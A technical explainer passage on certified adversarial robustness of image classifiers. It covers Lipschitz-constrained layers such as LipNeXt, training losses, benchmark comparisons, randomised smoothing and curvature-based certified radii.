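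One solution is to use the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a combination of wave patterns without changing its length as a vector. A convolution acts on each pattern separately, so with 64 channels its matrix splits into 1,024 matrices of size 64 by 64, one for each frequency. The convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each of these has spectral norm at most 1, so the engineer can enforce the bound by applying the Cayley transform to each one. This assumes circular padding, where the kernel wraps around from one edge of the image to the opposite edge.

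The smaller matrices contain complex numbers. About half of these matrices are redundant because the image contains only real numbers, leaving 544 to invert per layer at each training step. The network must also transform the data to frequencies and back in every layer, even after training. Converting the result into an ordinary kernel would avoid these transforms, but the kernel would be as large as the image, with 1,024 weights for each pair of channels instead of 9.

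Other methods work on the kernel itself. Spectral normalisation and AOL both have versions for convolutions, and the finished kernel takes no more computation to use than an ordinary one. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) produce orthogonal matrices with another formula, the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ), which they approximate with the first few terms of a series. Brau and colleagues point out that the network has to evaluate this series again for every input, so a more precise approximation makes the network slower.

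*LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also produces the kernel directly, using conditions related to LipSDP. The paper reports that the trained network, which consists of ordinary convolutions, runs orders of magnitude faster than networks that work with frequencies. The method also allows zero padding and pooling, which are hard to include in Fourier methods.

### Residual layers

A residual layer adds its input to the result of some transformation F, giving x + F(x). ResNets consist of such layers. The obvious bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of F, which is no use if the target is 1. The convex potential layer (CPL), which Meunier and colleagues introduced in 2022, subtracts a carefully chosen F instead:

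f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀ·r(Wx + b)

As before, r is the ReLU, and W can be any nonzero matrix. The Jacobian of the layer is I − (2/‖W‖²)·WᵀSW, where S is the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The symmetric matrix WᵀSW has eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖². Scaling it by 2/‖W‖² and subtracting the result from I gives a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

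The step 2/‖W‖² is the same for every neuron, and the direction that W stretches most determines it. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), from Araujo and colleagues (2023), gives each neuron its own step by using the diagonal matrix D from AOL:

f(x) = x − 2W·D⁻¹·r(Wᵀx + b)

The same inequality that justifies AOL shows that this layer is 1-Lipschitz. It also removes the need to estimate a spectral norm.

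### The Sandwich layer

All the methods so far bound each layer on its own. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, place weights on both sides of the activation and constrain them jointly:

output = √2·AᵀΨ·r(√2·Ψ⁻¹B·input + b)

Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. A version of the Cayley transform guarantees that the matrices A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. With one input and one neuron, A and B are numbers with A² + B² = 1. When the ReLU is on, the slope is 2AB, which is at most A² + B² = 1. The weight before the ReLU can be larger than 1 as long as the weight after it is small enough to compensate.

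Wang and Manchester prove that a chain of these layers, suitably scaled, can represent exactly the feed-forward networks that satisfy LipSDP's condition for a chosen bound. An engineer can therefore train a network with LipSDP's bound built in, without running LipSDP's slow optimisation.

The table compares four kinds of layer on a curve-fitting problem with one input. The target jumps between 0 and 1, so training pushes each network towards the steepest slope its bound allows. Each entry is the steepest slope that a search found, as a percentage of the proven bound.

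| Proven bound | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90.5% | 72.8% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 94.0% | 67.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

With a bound of 1, the individual AOL and orthogonal layers came within about 1% of their own bounds, but the complete networks reached about three quarters of theirs. The activations between the matrices therefore still make the bound somewhat loose, even when the matrices are orthogonal. In the Sandwich network, the spectral norms of the weight matrices multiply to 65.9, although its proven bound is 1. A search can miss the steepest point, so the true percentages may be somewhat higher, and a problem with one input is weak evidence of how tight the bounds are for images.

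Wang and Manchester also recorded training times for image classifiers.

| Layer | CIFAR-100: parameters | Time per pass through the data | TinyImageNet: parameters | Time per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 48 million | 73 s | 43 million | 270 s |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 48 million | 55 s | 43 million | 89 s |
| SLL | 118 million | 121 s | 314 million | 363 s |
| Sandwich | 48 million | 78 s | 37 million | 139 s |

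AOL has a simpler formula than the Cayley transform but was slower in both cases, so counting mathematical operations is evidently a poor way to predict running time on graphics processors.

### An optimiser that keeps the matrices orthogonal

The third approach starts with orthogonal matrices and changes them only in ways that keep them orthogonal. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, uses it to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

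The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices. An ordinary gradient step leaves this surface, just as a straight step from a point on a globe leaves its surface. Each LipNeXt update therefore has two parts.

First, the optimiser removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface. If X is the current matrix and G is the ordinary gradient, the corrected gradient is

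g = G − X·(XᵀG + GᵀX)/2

Suppose X is the identity and G has rows (3, 1) and (5, 2). Then g has rows (0, −2) and (2, 0). This removes the part of G that would have stretched or squeezed vectors and leaves an infinitesimal rotation.

Second, the optimiser turns this direction into a rotation by replacing X with X·exp(Δ), where Δ = −η·Xᵀg and η is the step size. Δ is skew-symmetric, and the exponential of any skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal. With η = 0.01 in the example, exp(Δ) is a rotation by 0.02 radians, or about one degree.

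The exact exponential takes too long to compute for large matrices, so LipNeXt uses the first terms of its series:

exp(Δ) = I + Δ + Δ²/2 + Δ³/6 + Δ⁴/24 + …

The method truncates the power series for the matrix exponential of Δ at the Δ² term if the Frobenius norm of Δ is below 0.05, at Δ³ if it is below 0.25, and at Δ⁴ if it is below 1. For larger updates it computes the full exponential. Large networks train with small steps, so the truncated series usually suffices, and an update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

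The shortened series produces a matrix that is not exactly orthogonal. In the example, the norm of Δ is 0.028 and the series stops at Δ², which makes vectors longer by two parts in 100 million. Ten thousand such updates would lengthen them by 0.02%. To stop these errors from accumulating, LipNeXt projects each matrix back onto the surface after every pass through the training data. It factors X into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ contains the singular values, and replaces X with UVᵀ. This sets every singular value to 1 and gives the orthogonal matrix closest to X. The factorisation takes a lot of computation, but doing it only once per pass keeps the total manageable.

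LipNeXt also adapts a standard method for stabilising training, averaging the current weights with earlier ones every few steps. The average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal. For example, the average of no rotation and a 90-degree rotation shrinks every vector by about 29%. LipNeXt instead adds up the recent updates Δ, returns to the earlier matrix and applies half of the total. Leaving out either this step or the projection lowered certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points.

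Anyone implementing the method should follow the paper's equations rather than its pseudocode, which omits the step that makes Δ skew-symmetric. Without that step, exp(Δ) is generally not a rotation.

### Replacing convolutions with shifts

This optimiser works on square matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent that updates a convolution kernel while keeping the convolution 1-Lipschitz, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. To combine information from neighbouring pixels, it moves some of the channels by one pixel and leaves the rest in place. In the standard version, a sixteenth of the channels move in each of the four directions. The shift wraps around at the edges, so it only rearranges numbers and preserves the length of every vector.

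Hu and colleagues justify this choice with the theorem that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves all lengths if and only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign.

The reason is easiest to see for a row of pixels. An image with a single pixel set to 1 produces a copy of the kernel. Two such images with different pixels set are at right angles, and an operation that preserves lengths also preserves right angles, so the two copies of the kernel must be at right angles too. But if the kernel's first and last non-zero entries, a and b, are d pixels apart, then two copies placed d pixels apart overlap only where a meets b. Their dot product is ab, which is not zero, so the copies are not at right angles.

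This argument requires the row to be long enough that the copies do not also overlap around the edge. The paper leaves out this condition, and the theorem is false without it. For example, on a row of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves every length. The exception hardly matters for real images, which are much larger than the kernel. It matters more that the theorem treats each channel separately, because convolutions that mix channels can preserve lengths with many non-zero entries, as the Cayley layers do.

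A complete LipNeXt block computes

output = σ(M·Rᵀ·shift(R·(X + p)) + b)

M and R are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each pixel. R makes the shift move different combinations of channels in different blocks. The vector p adds a learned number at each position, because a network that only shifts images in a circle otherwise has no information about where the image's edges are. The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged.

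All these operations are fast on modern hardware and work with 16-bit numbers. On a machine with eight H100 processors, a LipNeXt model with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet. BRONet, a 2025 network that uses Fourier transforms, took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters and had lower certified accuracy.

### Why ReLUs cannot produce |x|

LipNeXt uses absolute values instead of ReLUs because ReLUs can keep a network from reaching the slope that the bound allows. The simplest example is again |x| = r(x) + r(−x), a 1-Lipschitz function whose two weight matrices each have spectral norm √2. Dividing both matrices by √2, so that neither norm exceeds 1, gives |x|/2. No other weights within that limit give a steeper multiple of |x| in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs.

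Adding layers does not solve the problem. For the output to have slope 1 or −1, a small change in x must keep its full length through every layer, since no later layer can restore what an earlier one loses. A ReLU that is off removes its share of the change, so every ReLU in the first layer that responds to x must be on at every input, which makes the first layer linear. The same reasoning applies to each later layer in turn, so a network of this kind with slope 1 or −1 everywhere can only compute a straight line.

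Anil, Lucas and Grosse solve this in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) with an activation called GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it doesn't shrink small changes in them. With groups of two, GroupSort puts the larger value of each pair first. To produce |x|, the first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, which GroupSort turns into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. The last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 1.

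*Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) notes that GroupSort can also imitate a ReLU, because the larger of x and 0 is the ReLU of x. When LipNeXt's activation takes the absolute value of half the channels, it is equivalent to sorting in pairs with an orthogonal matrix applied before and after.

### Which functions these networks can approximate

Anil and colleagues also prove that GroupSort networks with constrained weights can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output as closely as desired, over any closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof rests on a general theorem about families of 1-Lipschitz functions. A family can approximate every such function if it meets two conditions:

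1. For any two inputs, and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between those inputs, some function in the family takes those values there.
2. The larger of any two functions in the family is also in the family, and so is the smaller.

Linear functions satisfy the first condition, and sorting provides the second.

However, Brau and colleagues point out that the result uses the maximum norm and does not carry over easily to the Euclidean norm that most certificates use. To take the larger of f and g, a network must compute both side by side. If both change by 1, the pair changes by 1 in the maximum norm but by √2 in the Euclidean norm, which breaks the constraint.

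*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves a Euclidean result for residual layers of the CPL type. These layers use ReLUs but avoid the ReLU's problem with |x|, because a CPL layer with W = 1 and b = 0 computes x − 2r(x), which equals −|x|. With two inputs and W = (−1, 1)/√2, it returns the larger input followed by the smaller one, as GroupSort does. Any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces is the maximum of several functions, each of which is the minimum of several linear functions. A chain of these layers can therefore build every 1-Lipschitz function of this kind exactly, and these functions can approximate any other 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely.

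This first theorem does not quite cover the networks that people use. It places no limit on the first matrix and applies only to networks whose overall constant happens to be at most 1. In practice, engineers also limit the norm of the first matrix, and Murari and colleagues say their theory does not show that such networks can approximate everything.

The second theorem describes a network that an engineer could build, with explicit limits on every layer. The network adds linear maps between the residual layers and needs only d + 3 neurons per layer for d input variables. It keeps a copy of the input in d neurons, so it can compute the linear pieces one at a time. It compares them in two more neurons and stores the best result so far in the last one. For a CIFAR-10 image the width would be 3,075, but the theorem sets no limit on the depth, which grows with the number of linear pieces.

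Both theorems concern functions with a single output, which is enough for a classifier with two classes. Murari and colleagues also show that networks can approximate functions with several outputs, but those networks may have a Lipschitz constant above 1. It is still an open question whether a practical family of 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with ten outputs, one for each CIFAR-10 class.

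## Training for a large certified radius, and what it costs

For a 1-Lipschitz network, the certified radius at an input is the margin divided by √2. The architecture fixes the bound on the Lipschitz constant, so training can enlarge the radius only by raising the margin. Brau and colleagues warn that a network trained without regard to its margins can produce correct certificates whose radii are close to zero.

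### Why an ordinary loss can leave the margin small

Most classifiers train with the cross-entropy loss. For scores F₁, …, F_C, it is −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of the correct class y:

p_y = exp(F_y/t) / (sum over all classes j of exp(Fⱼ/t))

The temperature t is normally 1, which suits a 1-Lipschitz network badly because the loss for a certified correct answer can be almost as high as for a guess. If there are ten classes and the correct one scores 0.2 higher than each of the others, the certified radius is 0.14, but softmax gives the correct class a probability of only 12%. The loss is then 2.12, compared with 2.30 when all ten scores are equal.

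When the scores are this close together, the loss is almost linear in the lead. Béthune and colleagues show that training then maximises the average lead over the training points, and the network may misclassify a small group of them if this increases the lead on the rest. They illustrate this with two classes, each with 90% of its points in one cluster and 10% in another. At a high temperature, the trained network treats the small clusters as noise.

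Lowering the temperature restores the accuracy but removes the pressure for a large margin. With t = 0.001, a lead of 0.01 over the other nine classes already brings the loss down to 0.0004, so further training can barely reduce it, yet the certified radius is only 0.007. Ordinary networks have much the same problem, because training one at t = 1 is equivalent to dividing its scores by L and training at t = 1/L, which is tiny when L is large.

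### Putting the target radius into the loss

The usual remedy is to choose a target radius ε and build it into the loss. Let

M(x, y) = F_y(x) − (the highest score of any other class)

This is the margin when the network is right, and it is negative when the network is wrong. The prediction is correct and certified at radius ε when M(x, y) exceeds √2·L·ε. The hinge loss measures how far the network falls short of this:

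max(0, √2·L·ε − M(x, y))

It is zero once the target is met, so training spends no further effort on that point.

A smoother version subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score before applying softmax:

loss = −t·log p_y, with F_y − m in place of F_y

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proposed the offset in 2018, and Prach and Lampert added the temperature in 2022. The offset m is typically set to √2·L·ε. The correct class's score must then exceed the next highest by more than m to keep even a narrow lead after the offset is applied.

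Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives a photograph of a cat the scores 0.5 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox". The prediction is correct and has a certified radius of 0.14. The target radius is 0.28, so m is 0.4. The temperature is 0.1.

| | No offset | Offset of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores divided by t | 5, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 1 |
| Probability of "cat" | 87% | 11% |
| Loss | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Fall in the loss per unit rise in the cat score | 0.13 | 0.89 |

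Without the offset, the loss on this image is close to zero, and training does little to change the image's scores. Adding the offset makes the gradient of the loss with respect to the cat score nearly seven times as large. The hinge loss here is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the smooth loss approaches this value as the temperature falls.

A higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) propose a way to set this scale automatically. They fix the temperature at 1 and adjust L instead, which has the same effect on the loss. After each pass through the training data, they divide the network's scores on held-out images by a number T, chosen so that its confidence matches how often it is right, and then replace L with L/T. If the network is overconfident, T is above 1 and L falls, which tightens the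 constraint. In one experiment, the best-calibrated network had L of about 32 and was much more accurate than one trained with L = 1.

### GloRo and logit annealing

GloRo (2021) adds an extra class, "abstain", with the score

F_abstain = (the second-highest score) + √2·L·ε

Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all C + 1 scores. A prediction is certified at radius ε exactly when "abstain" does not have the highest score. In the cat example, "abstain" scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which exceeds the cat's 0.5. Researchers later found flaws in the program that computes GloRo's certificates. EMMA, a 2023 loss from the same line of work, adjusts the offset for each image according to the strongest rival class, so training requires the large margin only where a rival class is close.

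Another approach, used by Singla and colleagues in 2022, rewards margin directly by subtracting γ·max(M(x, y), 0) from the cross-entropy, where γ sets the size of the reward. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), Lai, Huang and colleagues object that the gradient of this loss jumps where M = 0 and that the reward can dominate the cross-entropy. They also argue that a Lipschitz network has limited capacity and cannot raise all margins at once, so enlarging a margin that is already sufficient leaves less capacity for other images.

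Their logit-annealing loss, which they used to train BRONet, therefore fades out as an image becomes safe:

loss = −t·(1 − p_y)^β·log p_y

Here p_y includes the offset, and β controls how quickly the loss shrinks as p_y rises. With β = 5, the cat image above keeps 57% of its loss, while an image with p_y = 0.9 keeps 0.001%.

### How large the usual radii are

Researchers usually report certified robust accuracy at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. A radius of 36/255 allows one colour value of one pixel to change by 36 brightness steps, or 1,296 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by one step each. Changing every value by one step needs a radius of about 0.22, so a certificate at 36/255 does not cover it.

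On ImageNet, researchers also use a radius of 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white exceeds this radius, because it changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73. A distance of 1 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 photograph changes each value by about two thirds of a step. These certificates therefore rule out faint adversarial patterns, but do not cover a sticker on a road sign, a change of lighting or a small rotation.

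### Results on the standard datasets

In January 2026, Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt, trained with the EMMA loss, to earlier 1-Lipschitz networks. "Clean" accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images. For each dataset, the table includes BRONet and the earlier network with the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255.

| Images | Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
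|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL | 236 million | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
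| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| TinyImageNet | Sandwich | 39 million | 33.4% | 24.7% | 18.1% | 13.4% |
| TinyImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| TinyImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

LipNeXt has the best figures almost everywhere, but its gains on CIFAR-10 are small. There, a LipNeXt model about the size of BRONet has nearly the same clean accuracy, and its certified accuracy is 0.6 to 3.4 points higher. AOL is still ahead at a radius of 108/255 because its training favoured large radii, which also lowered its clean accuracy by about ten points.

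For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii. LiResNet is an earlier network from 2023.

| Radius | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | No | 18.8% | 14.2% |
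| 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 36/255, LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of the BRONet trained on extra generated images, although LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters. The improvement at radius 1 is larger, but the comparison is with a much smaller network.

Larger networks can reach higher certified accuracy. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer network in four steps, doubling the number of parameters each time. Certified accuracy at radius 1 rose by 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points with each step, from 22.9% to 30.0% overall. Adding depth helped less and stopped helping beyond 64 layers.

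### Why the accuracy is lower than that of ordinary networks

Ordinary classifiers exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the standard pretrained classifier used in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) has an accuracy of 88.6%, compared with 57.0% for the best LipNeXt.

Béthune and colleagues showed that a 1-Lipschitz network can represent any decision boundary that an ordinary network can, so the constraint alone does not make this loss unavoidable. With a well-chosen temperature or hinge margin, even their small convolutional network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Much of the loss comes from training for a large radius. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 57.0% when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. The architecture is the same, so the 16-point drop comes from the larger radius.

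Suppose, for example, that most images of cats are far from most images of dogs, but a few unusual cats lie close to a group of dogs. An accurate boundary has to pass between those cats and dogs, so every image near it has a small certified radius. Moving the boundary away from the dogs increases their radii but misclassifies the unusual cats. Béthune and colleagues prove that the classifier with the largest average certified radius, counting the radius as negative when the answer is wrong, can be wrong almost half the time even when the two classes do not overlap.

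Adversarially trained networks do better when tested with attacks. Brau and colleagues report that the best one on CIFAR-10 keeps 74% accuracy when every colour value can change by up to 8 brightness steps. Those changes can add up to a Euclidean distance of 1.74, twelve times the 36/255 radius, so comparing the percentages understates the gap between adversarial and certified training.

Part of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack comes from how they are measured. An attack may miss the worst change to an input, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A certified radius may be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary, so certified accuracy is a lower bound. If a network has 56% certified accuracy and 70% accuracy under attack at the same radius, its true robust accuracy is between 56% and 70%. Better certificates could raise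 the certified accuracy without changing the network's predictions.

### How much more data helps

Further enlarging LipNeXt without extra data raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy. This is called robust overfitting, in which the network achieves large margins on the training images but not on new ones. The CIFAR-10 table already shows a sign of it, since the larger LipNeXt has lower certified accuracy than the smaller one at radii 72/255 and 108/255.

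Training on images generated by a diffusion model reduces the problem. Brau and colleagues cite earlier work in which this raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and some of LipNeXt's gains on CIFAR-10 were larger.

| LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million parameters, no generated images | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million parameters, with generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
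| 512 million parameters, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Training on generated images added 11.6 points of certified accuracy at the largest radius. Then doubling the network's size added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but less than one point of certified accuracy at each of the two larger radii. The largest network reached 92.7% clean accuracy, so a useful certificate no longer has to reduce clean accuracy much on CIFAR-10.

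In 2025, Prach and Lampert found that on CIFAR-10 each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy. If that means percentage points, gaining 20 points would take 16 times as much data. Adversarial training also needs large increases in scale to improve accuracy. The network with 74% accuracy under attack trained on 300 million generated images, and its developers estimate that reaching a plateau of about 90% would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, a billion times the roughly 10²¹ they used.

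### Randomised smoothing

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the two leading ways to certify robustness to input changes measured by Euclidean distance. Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the class predicted most often. It puts no constraint on the network's layers.

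The vote is stable because moving the input slightly only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. To make this exact, let p(x) be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets a vote for some class. Let Φ⁻¹(p) be the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however erratic the classifier is. The proof has three steps:

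1. Write the noise as σz, where each entry of z has standard deviation 1. If x moves in a direction u of length 1, p changes at a rate of 1/σ times the average of v·(u·z), where v is 1 for a vote for the class and 0 otherwise.
2. For a given p, this average is largest if the votes for the class are exactly those with the largest values of u·z. It then equals the height of the bell curve at Φ⁻¹(p).
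3. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1 divided by that same height. The two heights cancel, which leaves a rate of at most 1/σ.

If the winning class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the gap between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B) can therefore shrink by at most 2/σ per unit of distance. The certified radius, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, is

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, probabilities of 90% and 10% give a radius of 0.64, and probabilities of 99% and 1% give 1.16. More noise raises the radius for the same probabilities but makes the images harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5, the typical change to a pixel value is half the brightness range.

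In 2022, Carlini and colleagues made this level of noise manageable by using a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. The cleaned image still differs from the original wherever the diffusion model misjudges the noise. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues searched for noise that caused the classifier to mislabel the cleaned image, then trained the classifier on those cleaned images. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 59% to 64%.

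### What the sampling costs

Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly, so the certificate relies on an estimate from random samples. Hedayatnia and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of each image to pick the likely top class, then 10,000 to make the estimate, and accept a 0.1% chance that it is too optimistic. If an engineer certifies 10,000 images this way, on average up to ten certificates may be wrong. Hu and colleagues argue that even this rate is too high for security-critical uses. A 1-Lipschitz network needs one run per image, and its certificate carries no risk of sampling error.

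Sampling also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies get the same vote, the engineer can conclude only that p_A is at least 99.93% at this confidence level. The radius then cannot exceed about 3.2σ, even if the true vote is unanimous. The deployed system also has to estimate the vote from new samples for each prediction, and it may abstain when the result is close.

Because certification takes so much computation, researchers usually test smoothing on small samples. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 500 images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 500 million runs of both the diffusion model and the classifier.

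### The two methods at equal radii

Published CIFAR-10 results for LipNeXt and smoothing use different radii. But certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows, so LipNeXt's results at nearby radii limit what its accuracy could be at the radii used for smoothing.

| Images | Radius | LipNeXt | Best smoothing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | Between 68.6% and 81.7% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | At most 55.8% | 63.4% |
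| ImageNet | 0.5 | Between 22.4% and 41.2% | 74% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% | 64% |

The best smoothing results on CIFAR-10 come from SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. The results on ImageNet come from Hedayatnia and colleagues.

The two methods may be about equal on CIFAR-10 at small radii, but smoothing does better at a radius of 0.5. On ImageNet it does much better. The 64% comes from only 100 test images, so it could easily be off by nine points in either direction, but even 55% would be far above 22.4%.

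Much of smoothing's advantage on ImageNet probably comes from being able to use existing networks. Hedayatnia and colleagues combined an 87-million-parameter pretrained classifier with a 552-million-parameter diffusion model. Hu and colleagues had to train LipNeXt under the Lipschitz constraint from the start. They leave pretraining it on large collections of images and text to future work, so nobody yet knows how much of the gap this would close.

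## Using curvature to tighten the guarantee

A Lipschitz bound applies the network's steepest slope at every input, even where the network is nearly flat. With a curvature bound M, an engineer can start from the gradient at each input instead, and for smooth networks the resulting guarantee can cover a larger radius. Proving a small enough M is difficult for a deep network.

### How far a function can be from its tangent

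Let f be a function with one output. If f were linear, its value at x + r would be f(x) + ∇f(x)·r, which is the value of its tangent there. The true value can differ because the gradient changes on the way from x to x + r. At distance t from x, the gradient differs from ∇f(x) by at most M·t. Adding up these differences over the whole distance ‖r‖ means integrating M·t, which gives M/2 times the squared distance:

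|f(x + r) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·r| ≤ (M/2)·‖r‖²

With M = 2, the function is within 0.01 of its tangent at a distance of 0.1, but may be up to 100 away from it at a distance of 10.

### Between two training points

Suppose two training points at 0 and 1 both have value 0, as in the earlier Lipschitz example. If the function has value v and slope s at the midpoint, its tangent there has value v − s/2 at x = 0 and v + s/2 at x = 1. The function is 0 at both ends, and each end is half a unit from the midpoint, so each tangent value is within (M/2)·0.5² = M/8 of zero. The slope terms cancel when the two tangent values are averaged, leaving v, so v is also within M/8 of zero.

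With M = 2, the midpoint value therefore lies within 0.25 of zero. This is the tightest possible bound for M = 2, because the function x(1 − x) has a curvature of 2 and reaches 0.25 at the midpoint. The slope of this function between the points is at most 1, so a Lipschitz bound would only place the midpoint value within 0.5 of zero.

If the points are h apart, the curvature bound is M·h²/8 and the Lipschitz bound is L·h/2. Halving the spacing divides the curvature bound by four but only halves the Lipschitz bound, so using curvature saves a lot of data when there are few input variables. With d variables, making the bound 100 times smaller takes about 10ᵈ times as many grid points using curvature and 100ᵈ times as many using the Lipschitz constant. Neither grid is possible for an image with 3,072 values.

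The curvature limit is looser beyond the data. At x = 3, the function may be as far as 6 from zero if M = 2, compared with 2 if L = 1. In directions where the data never vary, M alone gives no limit. For example, with two input variables and training points at (0, 0) and (1, 0), the function 1000·x₂ is zero at both points and has no curvature, but it is steep along x₂.

An engineer can rule out such a slope in the network by computing its gradient at the training points. But the labels don't include the gradient of the true function, so this doesn't bound the network's error in those directions. If a network exactly fits the training points at 0 and 1, its error at the midpoint is at most (M_f + M_g)/8, where M_f and M_g are the curvature bounds of the network and the true function. M_g is an assumption, like the Lipschitz constant of the true function.

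### The certified radius

A certified radius depends only on the network, so its gradient is available. Let m be the lead of the predicted class over one rival at x, G the norm of the lead's gradient at x, and M a bound on the lead's curvature. In the worst case, the input moves in the direction that lowers the lead fastest, and the lead curves downwards as sharply as M allows. After a distance r, the lead is still at least

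m − G·r − (M/2)·r²

Setting this to zero and solving for r gives the distance within which the rival cannot overtake:

r = (√(G² + 2Mm) − G)/M

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab derive this formula in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). The certified radius is the smallest r over all rival classes.

Suppose the lead at x is 1, its gradient there has norm 0.5, and M = 2. The curvature radius is then (√4.25 − 0.5)/2, or about 0.78. Using only a Lipschitz constant of 4 for the lead would give a radius of 1/4 = 0.25. But if the gradient at x has norm 4, the curvature radius falls to about 0.24, slightly below the Lipschitz radius.

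The curvature formula also guarantees a larger radius than Hein and Andriushchenko's local method when both start from the same information. In the earlier example of their method, the lead was 2 and its slope within distance R was at most 2 + 10R, so G = 2 and M = 10. Their method guaranteed a radius of only 0.36 because it assumes the steepest slope in the ball along the whole path, although the slope can reach that value only at the edge. The curvature formula adds up the slopes along the path and guarantees a radius of 0.46.

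A global M isn't strictly necessary. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, prove a version in which the curvature bound M(R) only has to hold within distance R of x:

radius = max over R > 0 of min { R, m / (G + (R/2)·M(R)) }

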